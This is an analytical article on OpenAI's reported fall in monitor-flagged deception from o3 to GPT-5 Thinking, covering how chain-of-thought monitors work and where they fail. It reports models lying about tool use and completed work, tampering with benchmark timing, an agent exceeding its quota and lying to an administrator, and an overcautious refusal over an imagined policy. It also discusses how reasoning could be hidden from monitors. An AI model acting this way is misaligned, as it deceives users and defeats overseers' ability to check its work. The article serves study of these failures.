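# Reported declines in deception by OpenAI's reasoning models in ChatGPT traffic, from o3 to GPT-5

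## What OpenAI counts as deception, and what o3 did

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported that GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model in that release, misled users less often than its predecessor, o3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an automated monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and results. The conversations it checked were representative of production traffic, meaning real exchanges between users and a deployed model rather than prompts that testers write.

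### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. There it may break a problem into steps, try an approach and drop it, or note search results. The user gets the answer and, in ChatGPT, a summary of the reasoning.

o3 came out in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, it could browse the web, run Python code and analyse files and images, and it could do these things in the middle of its reasoning. That matters here because a model with tools has a good deal to report about its own work: which pages it opened, whether the code ran, whether the tests passed. The user usually takes these reports on trust.

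OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests, another language model, or a person. It scores the attempt based on what it can detect, so an attempt that only looks successful can earn the same score as one that succeeded.

### The definition

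OpenAI defines deception as a user-facing response that "misrepresents [the model's] internal reasoning or the actions it took". A response counts as deceptive if what it tells the user doesn't match what the model did or thought, even if the model had no plan and did not intend harm.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks for a museum's opening hours, and the model's search tool returns an error twice. The model writes in its chain of thought that search is down and that museums of this kind usually open at ten. It then tells the user that it has checked the museum's website and that the doors open at ten. This is deception by OpenAI's definition even if the museum does open at ten, because the model falsely claims to have checked. OpenAI had seen its earlier models make up information in similar situations, when a browsing tool was unreliable.

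Suppose the search works but the website is out of date, so the model passes on the wrong hour. The answer is false, but it matches the model's reasoning and actions, so it is an honest error. OpenAI tracks such errors separately as hallucinations, using a grading model with web access to check the factual claims in a response.

The two measures can move independently. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI found that o3 answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for its predecessor o1, but also hallucinated more, at 33% compared with 16%. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong. Neither score shows whether o3 was candid about what it knew. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which introduces a test of whether models lie under pressure, argues that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy instead. On its own test, larger models were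 more accurate but no more honest.

The definition covers some deception that no one can find by reading the chain of thought. In the museum example, the chain of thought might never mention the error code, or might record a successful search. The answer would still meet the definition because it misrepresents the model's actions, and someone could detect this by checking a log of the tool calls. But when a model misrepresents its *reasoning*, the chain of thought is the only readable evidence, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) calls it an open research question whether that text accurately reflects a model's thinking.

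Eight months earlier, OpenAI had used a different definition for o1, which covered knowingly giving a user incorrect information, or leaving out crucial information in a way that could create a false belief. An early monitor applied this definition to about 102,000 responses to synthetic prompts and flagged 180 of them, or 0.17%. In about half of those, the model imagined a policy and withheld help because of it. In one, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university, and the model concluded that this would be academic cheating and refused. OpenAI did not consider this to be deception as such, though its monitor flagged it as an intentional omission.

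Another flagged response fits both definitions much better. A user asked for papers on a technical problem, and the model supplied several even though, by OpenAI's reading, its chain of thought suggested it knew it could not find any. OpenAI staff searched for the first paper, a 2018 article on X-ray optics, and could not find it. The 0.17% can't be used as a baseline for o3's 4.8% because the definition, the monitor and the prompts all differed.

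### Why training might produce it

OpenAI's explanation is that a model in reinforcement learning may learn to cheat, to sound surer than it is, or to trick a fallible grader, because it earns a high reward when this succeeds. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, says that reasoning models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task".

A little arithmetic shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose a task is impossible, and the model can either fake a result or admit failure. The grader catches a fake with probability *q* and gives it 0; a fake that gets through earns 1. Faking therefore earns 1 − *q* on average. Call the reward for an honest admission *a*. Faking pays better whenever

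1 − *q* > *a*.

If the grader gives no reward for an admission, *a* is 0. Even if it catches nine fakes in ten, faking still has an expected reward of 0.1, compared with 0 for admitting. Better detection weakens the incentive to fake, but reverses it only if the grader also rewards admissions or penalizes the fakes it catches.

Ordinary benchmarks contain a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares o4-mini, a smaller model released with o3, with the small version of GPT-5 Thinking on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and the newer model 52%. As a result, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong, according to the GPT-5 system card. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.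 A guess is not deceptive in itself, but it becomes so when the chain of thought is full of doubt and the answer shows none.

Pre-release tests provide direct evidence that o3 would exploit a weak scorer. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated early versions of the model. According to OpenAI's summary, METR detected attempts at reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) in roughly 1% of all task attempts. In one task, o3 had to make a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. It successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run. Because these were tests and not training, they don't show where o3 learned this behavior, but it is the sort of behavior OpenAI's account predicts.

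OpenAI attributes deception partly to reinforcement learning, but says models may also learn some of it earlier, in pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of human text, some of it deceptive.

### What o3 did

OpenAI says o3 sometimes misreported what it had done, passed off unfinished tasks as finished, or invented past experiences. For the model's false claims about its actions, OpenAI cites a study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI research company.

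Neil Chowdhury, Daniel Johnson and colleagues at Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They first talked to the model themselves. Then they built an AI agent to hold many more conversations aimed at drawing out the behaviour they had seen, and sorted the transcripts with automated classifiers. In one exchange, a user asked for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and claimed to have produced it by running Python code, though it had no tool for running code in that conversation. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3 said it had made a mistake copying the result.

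The second half of that exchange is arguably worse than the first. According to a passage that Futurism quoted from the study, o3 defended its made-up outputs when users questioned them. It even claimed to have done its computations on an external MacBook Pro, which did not exist, and copied the results into ChatGPT. The Transluce team went looking for such cases, so their work shows that the behaviour existed and what it looked like, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet it.

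Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found something closer to a cover-up. In a test OpenAI describes, an agent had 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and ran the job. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, the agent said it had stayed within the original limit and gave a false explanation for why the job had worked. In a separate test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for administrator rights, and then used it. Apollo gives the model a goal and strongly nudges it to pursue that goal, so these cases are more contrived than a chat about prime numbers.

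OpenAI's grader theory explains false reports of finished work better than it explains the story about a MacBook. A coding model can earn reward by reporting that an unfinished job is done if the grader reads the report and does not run the code. It is harder to see why any grader would have rewarded the MacBook story. A human programmer could truthfully say such a thing, though, and a model trained on human text may be filling in what a person in its position would say. OpenAI's definition of deception covers any response that misrepresents the model's actions, whatever the cause. The cause matters a great deal for the remedy, however, because changing how graders treat failure might stop the false reports of finished work but not the claims about an imaginary laptop.

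The everyday form of deception is probably a false report of what the model did. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), published a month after GPT-5, lists pretending to have completed a task as an example of the most common failures in deployed models.

### Three explanations for a lower count

OpenAI presents the fall from 4.8% to 2.1% as a gain in honesty. That would be a **changed disposition**, meaning that when a tool is down or a file is missing, GPT-5 Thinking admits it where o3 would have pretended otherwise.

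The count could also fall because the newer model has fewer occasions to deceive, since a model that completes its task has no failure to hide. This is plausible because OpenAI reports that GPT-5 is better at using tools, and that its responses when thinking are about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. Suppose, for illustration, that o3 ran into trouble in 10% of its responses and bluffed in 48% of those, so that 4.8% of all its responses were deceptive. A newer model could lower that rate to 2.1% by running into trouble in only 4.4% of its responses and bluffing just as often when it did, or by running into trouble in the same 10% and bluffing in 21% of those. Users would be better off in both cases, but only the second model is more honest when something goes wrong.

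The remaining possibility is **changed measurement**. The flag rate is the share of responses the monitor labels deceptive, and the monitor both misses some deception and flags some honest responses. If GPT-5 Thinking's chain of thought reveals less than o3's did, the flag rate can drop while the deception continues. OpenAI itself raises this problem for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Training against scheming may remove it or may teach the model to hide it better, and the two outcomes look the same from outside. Most bluffing about a failed search is far simpler than scheming, but a monitor that depends on what the model writes down can miss either one if the model doesn't write it down.

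These explanations can all be partly true. If the search tool always fails in a test, every model has the same opportunity to bluff, so better tool use can't explain a difference in the results. However, a model might behave well because it has recognised the test. Real conversations largely avoid this problem, but nobody controls how often the tool fails in them.

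## The count in ChatGPT traffic: 4.8% for o3, 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to admit when it could not do a task. To check whether this had reduced deception in ordinary use, OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of production traffic, with responses from o3 and from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

### How the count worked

The monitor, itself a language model, checked the chain of thought behind each response for deception. It flagged 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5 Thinking. A second classifier then sorted the deception by type.

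The count depends on access to the chain of thought, because a false claim to have checked a museum's website reads the same as a true one. OpenAI had already used the same techniques to catch misbehaviour while training its reasoning models, and had found them highly effective.

This method works only on models that write a chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that models without readable reasoning may also deceive users, and that this is much harder to study. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a system of several models, in which a router sends most questions to a faster model and the harder ones to GPT-5 Thinking. The 2.1% therefore covers only GPT-5 Thinking, not all GPT-5 responses in ChatGPT.

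The rates are also per response, and a conversation often contains several. If each response had an independent 4.8% chance of being flagged as deceptive, a conversation with ten responses would have about a 39% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.952¹⁰). At 2.1%, the chance would be about 19%. Flags probably cluster, since a model that has invented a result may go on to defend it, as o3 did with its prime number. The real shares should therefore be lower, but a long conversation was still more likely to contain a flag than a single response was to be flagged.

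### What the monitor flagged

OpenAI describes some of the flagged responses as relatively minor and others as more concerning. The headline rates weight every flag equally, so an answer that hides a small doubt counts as much as a false report that a program passed its tests.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5 Thinking had a lower rate than o3 in every category it measured except one. Later documents give a good idea of what most of the categories were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks deceptive behaviours "originally discussed in the GPT-5 system card" and adds two that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for needless confirmation, and calculator hacking, which means doing sums in the browser tool while giving the impression of having searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), also from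 OpenAI, defines a slightly refined set of categories, which contains six kinds of deception without the two additions. The examples in the table are the cases described earlier, plus three hypothetical ones.

| Category | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | Claiming to have checked the museum's website |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question when it has not | Handing over half a program as the whole (hypothetical) |
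| Fabricated facts | Presents information as true though its chain of thought indicates otherwise | o1's list of papers it apparently knew it could not find |
| Conceals uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | Stating a guessed date without a hedge (hypothetical) |
| Claims real-world experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | o3's MacBook Pro |
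| Claims background work | Tells the user it is working in the background when it is not | Promising a report in an hour, with nothing running (hypothetical) |

This list can't exactly match the 2025 categories, because it doesn't include the one that rose. In that category, GPT-5 Thinking chose not to cite sources even though the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user) required it to. OpenAI says that in many of these cases the model had no relevant citations to give.

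If that is right, many of these flags have little to do with deception. If a model takes its answer from web pages and leaves out the links, the user loses a way to check the answer and may not realise it came from the web, which is arguably misleading. But if the model answers from what it learned in training, there may be nothing to cite, and inventing a reference would be far worse than giving none. Leaving out the citation then breaks an instruction but doesn't seem to misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions.

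The citation cases appear to be included in the headline rates. If so, they make the improvement look smaller than it was in the other categories. Suppose, as a made-up example, that citation cases rose from 0.2% of responses to 0.4%. The other cases would then have fallen from 4.6% to 1.7%, a drop of 63%.

### The size of the drop, and whether it could be chance

The drop from 4.8% to 2.1% is 2.7 percentage points, or 56% of o3's rate. About one in 21 responses was flagged for o3, compared with about one in 48 for GPT-5 Thinking. Both rates are approximate, and from rounding alone, the relative drop could be anywhere from 55% to 58%.

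OpenAI did not publish the number of responses behind either rate, the dates of the conversations, or confidence intervals. It also did not say whether the two models answered the same prompts, so one model may have received harder requests. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, OpenAI reported an offline evaluation on a fixed set of messages separately from an online measurement in live traffic. It did not label the deception count as either offline or online.

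OpenAI has since given this kind of detail for other counts. Williams and colleagues analysed about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations from 7 August to 11 November 2025, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (the service through which developers use the models), and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out conversations with file attachments, because their software could not process them. Leaving those out could affect a count of deception, since a model might pretend to have read a file it can't open. Their sample begins on the day GPT-5 came out, so it can't be the source of the 2.1%, which came from a version that was not yet final. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the August count had similar exclusions.

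The missing sample size raises the question of whether OpenAI could have drawn an unlucky batch of o3 responses and a lucky batch from GPT-5 Thinking. The standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary from one random sample to another, gives a way to check. For two independent samples of *n* responses each, the standard error of the difference between the rates is

√[(0.048 × 0.952 + 0.021 × 0.979) / *n*].

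If each rate came from 1,000 responses, the standard error of the difference would be 0.81 percentage points, and the 2.7-point gap would be about 3.3 standard errors. If the two models really had the same flag rate, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand comparisons. With 10,000 responses per model, the standard error would be 0.26 points and the gap about 10 standard errors. The gap would fall below two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, only if each sample had fewer than about 360 responses. OpenAI called its set of conversations large, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

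This calculation treats the responses as independent, which they may not be. In an extreme case, where each conversation supplied ten responses that were either all deceptive or all honest, a sample of 10,000 responses would be only as informative as 1,000 independent ones, but the gap would still be 3.3 standard errors. If both models answered the same prompts, the standard error would probably be smaller than calculated, because a difficult prompt would tend to elicit deception from both.

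Chance is harder to rule out for individual categories. If a category fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 10,000 responses per model, the number of flags would drop from 30 to 20. That difference is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be noise. OpenAI's finding that all categories but one improved and the rise in missing citations therefore both need much more data to support them than the overall drop does.

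A larger sample would help to rule out chance, but not a change in how much deception the monitor catches.

### The other 4.8%

OpenAI also reports 4.8% as the share of GPT-5 Thinking's responses that contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22.0% for o3. Someone who confuses this with the deception measure, on which o3 scored 4.8%, could conclude that GPT-5 Thinking was no better than o3.

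OpenAI used its hallucination grader to check the facts in responses to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, with browsing switched on. When people independently assessed the same claims, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Relative drop |
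|---|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged as deceptive | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |
| Responses with at least one major factual error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| Factual claims with a minor or major error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |

OpenAI presumably rounded the 78% to "about 80%" in its launch announcement, which refers to factual errors in general, not only major ones.

Judging by the monitor's flags, most of o3's major errors seem to have been honest mistakes. The monitor flagged 4.8% of responses for deception, while 22.0% contained a major error. Even if every flagged response also contained a major error, more than three quarters of the responses with major errors would have drawn no flag. This assumes that the two measurements covered similar traffic, which is likely but not certain.

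The factual results also somewhat support the idea that GPT-5 Thinking had fewer occasions to deceive. It averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with 7.7 for o3, so its lower error rate did not come from saying much less. These figures aren't enough to work out how much of the drop in deception is due to fewer occasions, because they don't cover how often either model got into difficulty or what it then told the user.

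### How people received the figures

At the launch, OpenAI's researchers called GPT-5 "significantly less deceptive" than earlier models, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its long-awaited flagship model GPT-5*. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* quoted the company's broader promise of "more honest responses", especially on tasks that are impossible or lack key tools. The Decoder, a technology news site, illustrated that promise with one of OpenAI's controlled tests, in which the models had to answer questions about missing images.

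*Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, welcomed the production count six days after GPT-5's launch. It treated the monitoring as far more consequential for AI safety than the performance gains that dominated the coverage. AEI reported both rates and argued that no developer of leading models had previously said explicitly that it was monitoring its models' reasoning in real-world use. It also warned that the method may not last, because future training could make chains of thought unreadable, and that models already leave important details out of them.

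AEI imprecisely describes the 4.8% as the share of o3's responses with "deceptive reasoning". Under OpenAI's definition, the deception is in the answer, and the reasoning may be honest. For example, if the chain of thought shows that a search failed, the monitor can use it to catch an answer claiming that the search worked.

Peters (2025), in *OpenAI gets caught vibe graphing*, a report for The Verge, pointed out an error in a chart of deception results from OpenAI's GPT-5 launch livestream. The chart gave GPT-5 a "coding deception" rate of 50.0% and o3 a rate of 47.4%, yet GPT-5 had the shorter bar. The system card lists a rate of 17% for GPT-5 Thinking on its coding deception test, which suggests that the bar was roughly right and the label wrong. The error does not affect the 4.8% and 2.1% figures, which come from ChatGPT traffic rather than this controlled test.

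A more serious objection to the count is that outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of both rates. OpenAI trained the models, built the monitor, chose the conversations and published the result, and outsiders don't have the conversations or chains of thought they would need to repeat the work.

Another objection is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on specific situations in which earlier models had deceived users, such as broken tools and missing information. The model might have learned to be honest in those situations without becoming more honest in general. The production count partly answers this objection, because real users bring problems that OpenAI didn't design. But users also often encounter broken tools and forget attachments, so an improvement limited to those situations could still explain much of the drop.

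OpenAI called its measures against deception imperfect and said it was "concerning" that its models might still deceive users in a small fraction of interactions. At a rate of 2.1%, the monitor would flag about 21,000 of every million responses.

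## How far the monitor can be trusted

If the monitor missed more deception in GPT-5 Thinking's responses than in o3's, or raised fewer false alarms on them, the flag rate could have fallen even if both models deceived users equally often.

### OpenAI's validation of the monitor

OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It estimated that 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision) and that the monitor flagged 84% of all deceptive responses (its recall). If the set contained 100 deceptive responses, the monitor would have missed 16 of them and wrongly flagged about 20 honest ones.

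OpenAI did not publish the size of this set, the share of its conversations that were deceptive, or how it decided which ones were. It also gave only one pair of figures, not separate figures for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

Recall is harder to estimate than precision because it requires knowing about deceptive responses that the monitor missed, whereas precision only requires reading the flagged responses and counting the mistakes. If a chain of thought contained no hint that the model had invented a search result, the labellers could easily have taken the response for an honest one. The 84% therefore probably overstates how much of all deception the monitor catches.

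The figures also combine several types of deception, and the monitor may catch some types more easily than others. Suppose it catches 95% of invented tool results but only 60% of answers that conceal a doubt. If invented tool results make up 70% of o3's deception but only 30% of GPT-5 Thinking's, and concealed doubts make up the rest, recall would be about 85% for o3 and 71% for GPT-5 Thinking, even though the monitor catches each type equally well in both models. With equal precision, the real decline in deception would then be about 48% instead of 56%.

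### Why the 81% may not apply to ChatGPT traffic

Precision depends on how common deception is. If half of 1,000 responses were deceptive, a monitor with a recall of 84% that wrongly flags 1% of honest responses would make 420 correct flags and 5 false ones, for a precision of 99%. If only 20 were deceptive, the same monitor would make about 17 correct flags and 10 false ones, for a precision of 63%.

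This puts a limit on what OpenAI's validation set can have looked like. Let *d* be the share of the set that was deceptive, and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of honest responses that the monitor wrongly flagged. A precision of 81% and a recall of 84% imply

*f* = 0.84 × (0.19 / 0.81) × *d* / (1 − *d*) ≈ 0.197 × *d* / (1 − *d*).

If half the set was deceptive, the monitor's false positive rate, *f*, was 19.7%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged about a fifth of all honest responses in ChatGPT, but it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses in total. False alarms alone would have exceeded 2.1% unless the deceptive share of the set, *d*, was about 10% or less.

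So either at least nine in ten of the validation conversations were honest, or the monitor had a lower false-positive rate in real traffic than in the validation set. The second is quite plausible, because people who build a test set often include borderline cases, while ordinary traffic is full of recipes and email drafts that a monitor is unlikely to mistake for deception. But in that case we can't infer much from the 81% about how many of the production flags were correct.

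### How wrong the monitor would have to be

If the monitor's precision was 81% for both models in production, it correctly flagged 3.9% of o3's responses and 1.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. If its recall was also the same for both, at 84%, the true rates of deception were 4.6% and 2.0%, and the decline was still 56%.

If deception had not declined, GPT-5 Thinking's true rate would also be 4.6%, and the monitor would have caught only 1.7 percentage points of it. Its recall would then be about 37% for GPT-5 Thinking, though it caught five in six of o3's deceptive responses. A smaller loss of recall is more plausible, but it would explain only part of the drop. If recall fell to 60%, GPT-5 Thinking's true rate would be 2.8%, still 39% below o3's.

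Equal precision is a slightly odd assumption, though, because precision should fall as deception becomes rarer. It makes more sense to hold the false-positive rate constant. If π is the true rate of deception and *F* is the flag rate, then

*F* = 0.84π + *f*(1 − π), which gives π = (*F* − *f*) / (0.84 − *f*).

The table shows the results for several false-positive rates, with recall at 84% for both models.

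| False-positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, GPT-5 Thinking | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 56% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 63% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 71% |
| 1.5% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 82% |

If the monitor's false-positive rate is about the same for both models, the reported figures understate the relative decline, because false alarms make up a larger share of the lower flag rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 80% of o3's flags would be correct, compared with 53% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The monitor's recall on GPT-5 Thinking would then have to fall to 25%, not 37%, for the true rate of deception to be unchanged.

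The monitor may also have raised more false alarms on o3 than on GPT-5 Thinking. Assuming equal recall on both models, this would explain the whole drop only if the monitor wrongly flagged at least 2.8% of o3's honest responses and more than half of its flags on o3 were mistakes. That would be much worse than its measured precision of 81%, at which 19% of flags are mistakes.

Smaller differences of this kind do occur. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of coding tasks, a monitor raised more false alarms on GPT-5.6 Sol because that model's reasoning included shortcuts it tried and then reverted, which looked suspicious but did not count as cheating. If o3 considered bluffing and then decided against it more often than GPT-5 Thinking did, the 2025 monitor could likewise have raised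 more false alarms on o3.

### Whether GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning is harder to read

The monitor's recall could have fallen if GPT-5 Thinking's chain of thought gave it less usable information. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which monitorability can fail. The relevant information may be missing from the text, which is a failure of faithfulness, or it may be there in a form the monitor can't understand, which is a failure of legibility. For example, if a model's search fails, leaving the failure out of the chain of thought would be a faithfulness problem, while recording it in private shorthand would be a legibility problem.

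A monitor can follow a chain of thought that doesn't record every step. If a model leaves 2 × 2 = 4 out of a long multiplication, a monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the working. Guan and colleagues therefore care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Guan introduced a suite of 13 monitorability evaluations across 24 environments. In each, one model does a task, a second model (the monitor) answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with the truth. In some evaluations, they change the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the first model's answer. In others, they use mathematics problems that can be solved only with certain theorems and ask which steps the model took. In a third group, they ask about a property of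 the output that they can check reliably, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which equals their product. The rates are the true positive rate (recall) and the true negative rate, the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.25. Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on how common the misbehaviour is, because neither rate does.

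In the tests with hints, a model would sometimes have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose it gives a certain answer in 20% of runs without a hint and in 70% of runs with one. Of every 70 hinted runs with that answer, about 20 would have had it anyway, so a good monitor should attribute only about 50 to the hint. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. With so few runs, a hint with no effect will seem to have one about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that didn't exist. To fix this, the team now uses 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score. When they applied the fix to one training run, an apparent drop in monitorability turned out to be noise.

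In April 2026, OpenAI added corrected results to its GPT-5 system card. Averaged across the test environments, GPT-5 Thinking had higher monitorability than o3 when the monitor saw only the chain of thought. This is the most direct public evidence on whether the drop in flags came from less readable reasoning, and it suggests that it did not. For example, if the monitor caught 80% of o3's deception and 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's, with equal precision, then deception fell by 61%, more than the 56% drop in the flag rate.

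The evidence is still indirect. The suite mostly tests for things other than everyday bluffing, although one evaluation, Flaky Tools, sounds similar to the failed museum search. The monitor in these tests was GPT-5 Thinking, which may be better at interpreting its own style of reasoning than o3's. OpenAI has not said which model it used as the monitor in the production count. Monitorability also generally rises with the length of the chain of thought, so an average over hard test problems may not apply to ordinary chats, where a model might think only briefly.

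The factual-error count is a separate check because its grader did not rely on the chain of thought. If GPT-5 Thinking had kept bluffing and merely stopped writing down its doubts, many of those bluffs should still have shown up as false claims. The share of responses with a major factual error fell by 78%. This makes it unlikely that the model was inventing facts as often as before, though it doesn't rule out hidden bluffs that happened to be right, or false claims about its own actions.

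### Whether the model could hide its reasoning on purpose

OpenAI also tests controllability, which is how well a model can change its chain of thought on request. The test suite, CoT-Control, pairs ordinary benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. Other instructions require only lowercase letters or a given word at the end of every sentence. A model that can't follow such instructions would probably struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. Scores in the original study ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for the most controllable model.

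OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking had low controllability, similar to o3's, which makes deliberate concealment an unlikely explanation for the lower flag rate. However, training may have made the model less likely to write certain things down, even if it isn't deliberately concealing them.

### The risk that training hides intent

If a grader reads the chain of thought and lowers the reward whenever it finds a plan to bluff, the model can avoid the penalty by not bluffing, or by bluffing without writing down the plan. Both earn the same reward, and both lower the flag rate of a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

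For this reason, Guan and colleagues say, OpenAI aims "to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". The GPT-5 system card also says that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' reasoning as faithful and legible as possible. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 Thinking for honestly admitting that it could not complete a task, but did not say whether the graders could see the chain of thought. If they judged only the answer, this training did not directly reward the model for making its reasoning look better.

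OpenAI has accidentally let some graders see models' chains of thought during training. It found these cases after building a system to detect them and scanning earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 successor to GPT-5 Thinking. Redwood, an AI safety research nonprofit, had seen an early draft of OpenAI's findings. Anthropic, a rival developer, made a similar mistake that exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for several models. Redwood reports no such accident for o3 or GPT-5 Thinking.

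OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done much harm. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer said the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. But the checks could have missed a small effect, which may be enough to do harm in a very large training run. In Redwood's hypothetical example, one in a thousand of the affected attempts mentions a goal of seeking power, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same.

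Everyday bluffing is probably much more common than that example. A grader that penalised visible bluffing would have had many more chances to teach a model to conceal it, but monitorability tests would also detect this concealment more easily. The fact that GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 is therefore more reassuring about bluffing than about rare and extreme goals.

Some risk remains even when graders never see the chain of thought because, as Redwood Research notes, training on a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning. A model that learns to write confident answers might also start to write confident thoughts, leaving a monitor fewer doubts to compare with the answer. Redwood also points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. It thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small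 amount of accidental chain-of-thought grading.

Spillover might even have made GPT-5 Thinking easier to monitor. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting failure, so it may have learned to acknowledge problems in its chain of thought as well as in its answer. That would fit the model's higher monitorability, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect.

### Monitorability after GPT-5

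Later models have been harder to monitor, though at first only slightly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5 Thinking but slightly more monitorable than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which was released between the two. The main declines were in a test with hints from memory and a test for scheming.

OpenAI's staff read samples from both tests and attributed much of the decline to the tests. In many of the memory cases, the model's chain of thought openly used the hint and the monitor flagged this, but the grader detected no effect on the final answer and counted the flag as a false alarm. In some of the scheming cases, the monitor flagged behaviour that was generally suspicious but wasn't the specific failure being graded. OpenAI then dropped both tests until it could improve them. Its reasons seem sound, but removing the tests with the worst declines also makes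 later models look more monitorable. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote much shorter chains of thought than GPT-5 Thinking on these same two tests, so some of the decline may have been real.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, without those tests, the next model is about as monitorable as the rest of the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.5 did worse on two tests with health questions, and OpenAI judged that both declines were real. In one of these tests, the prompt included the patient's own guess at a diagnosis. The model's reasoning treated the guess with caution, often raising the possibility that it was a trap, and never visibly cited it as evidence. But the model was more likely to give that diagnosis as its answer when the prompt included the guess. A monitor reading the reasoning would reasonably conclude that the guess had no influence.

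The larger change came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the model's launch, describes as less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to OpenAI, most of the difference comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly so. The gap narrows when the two models reason at similar length, but it remains on some tests. On some coding tasks, Astra described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI did not take this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

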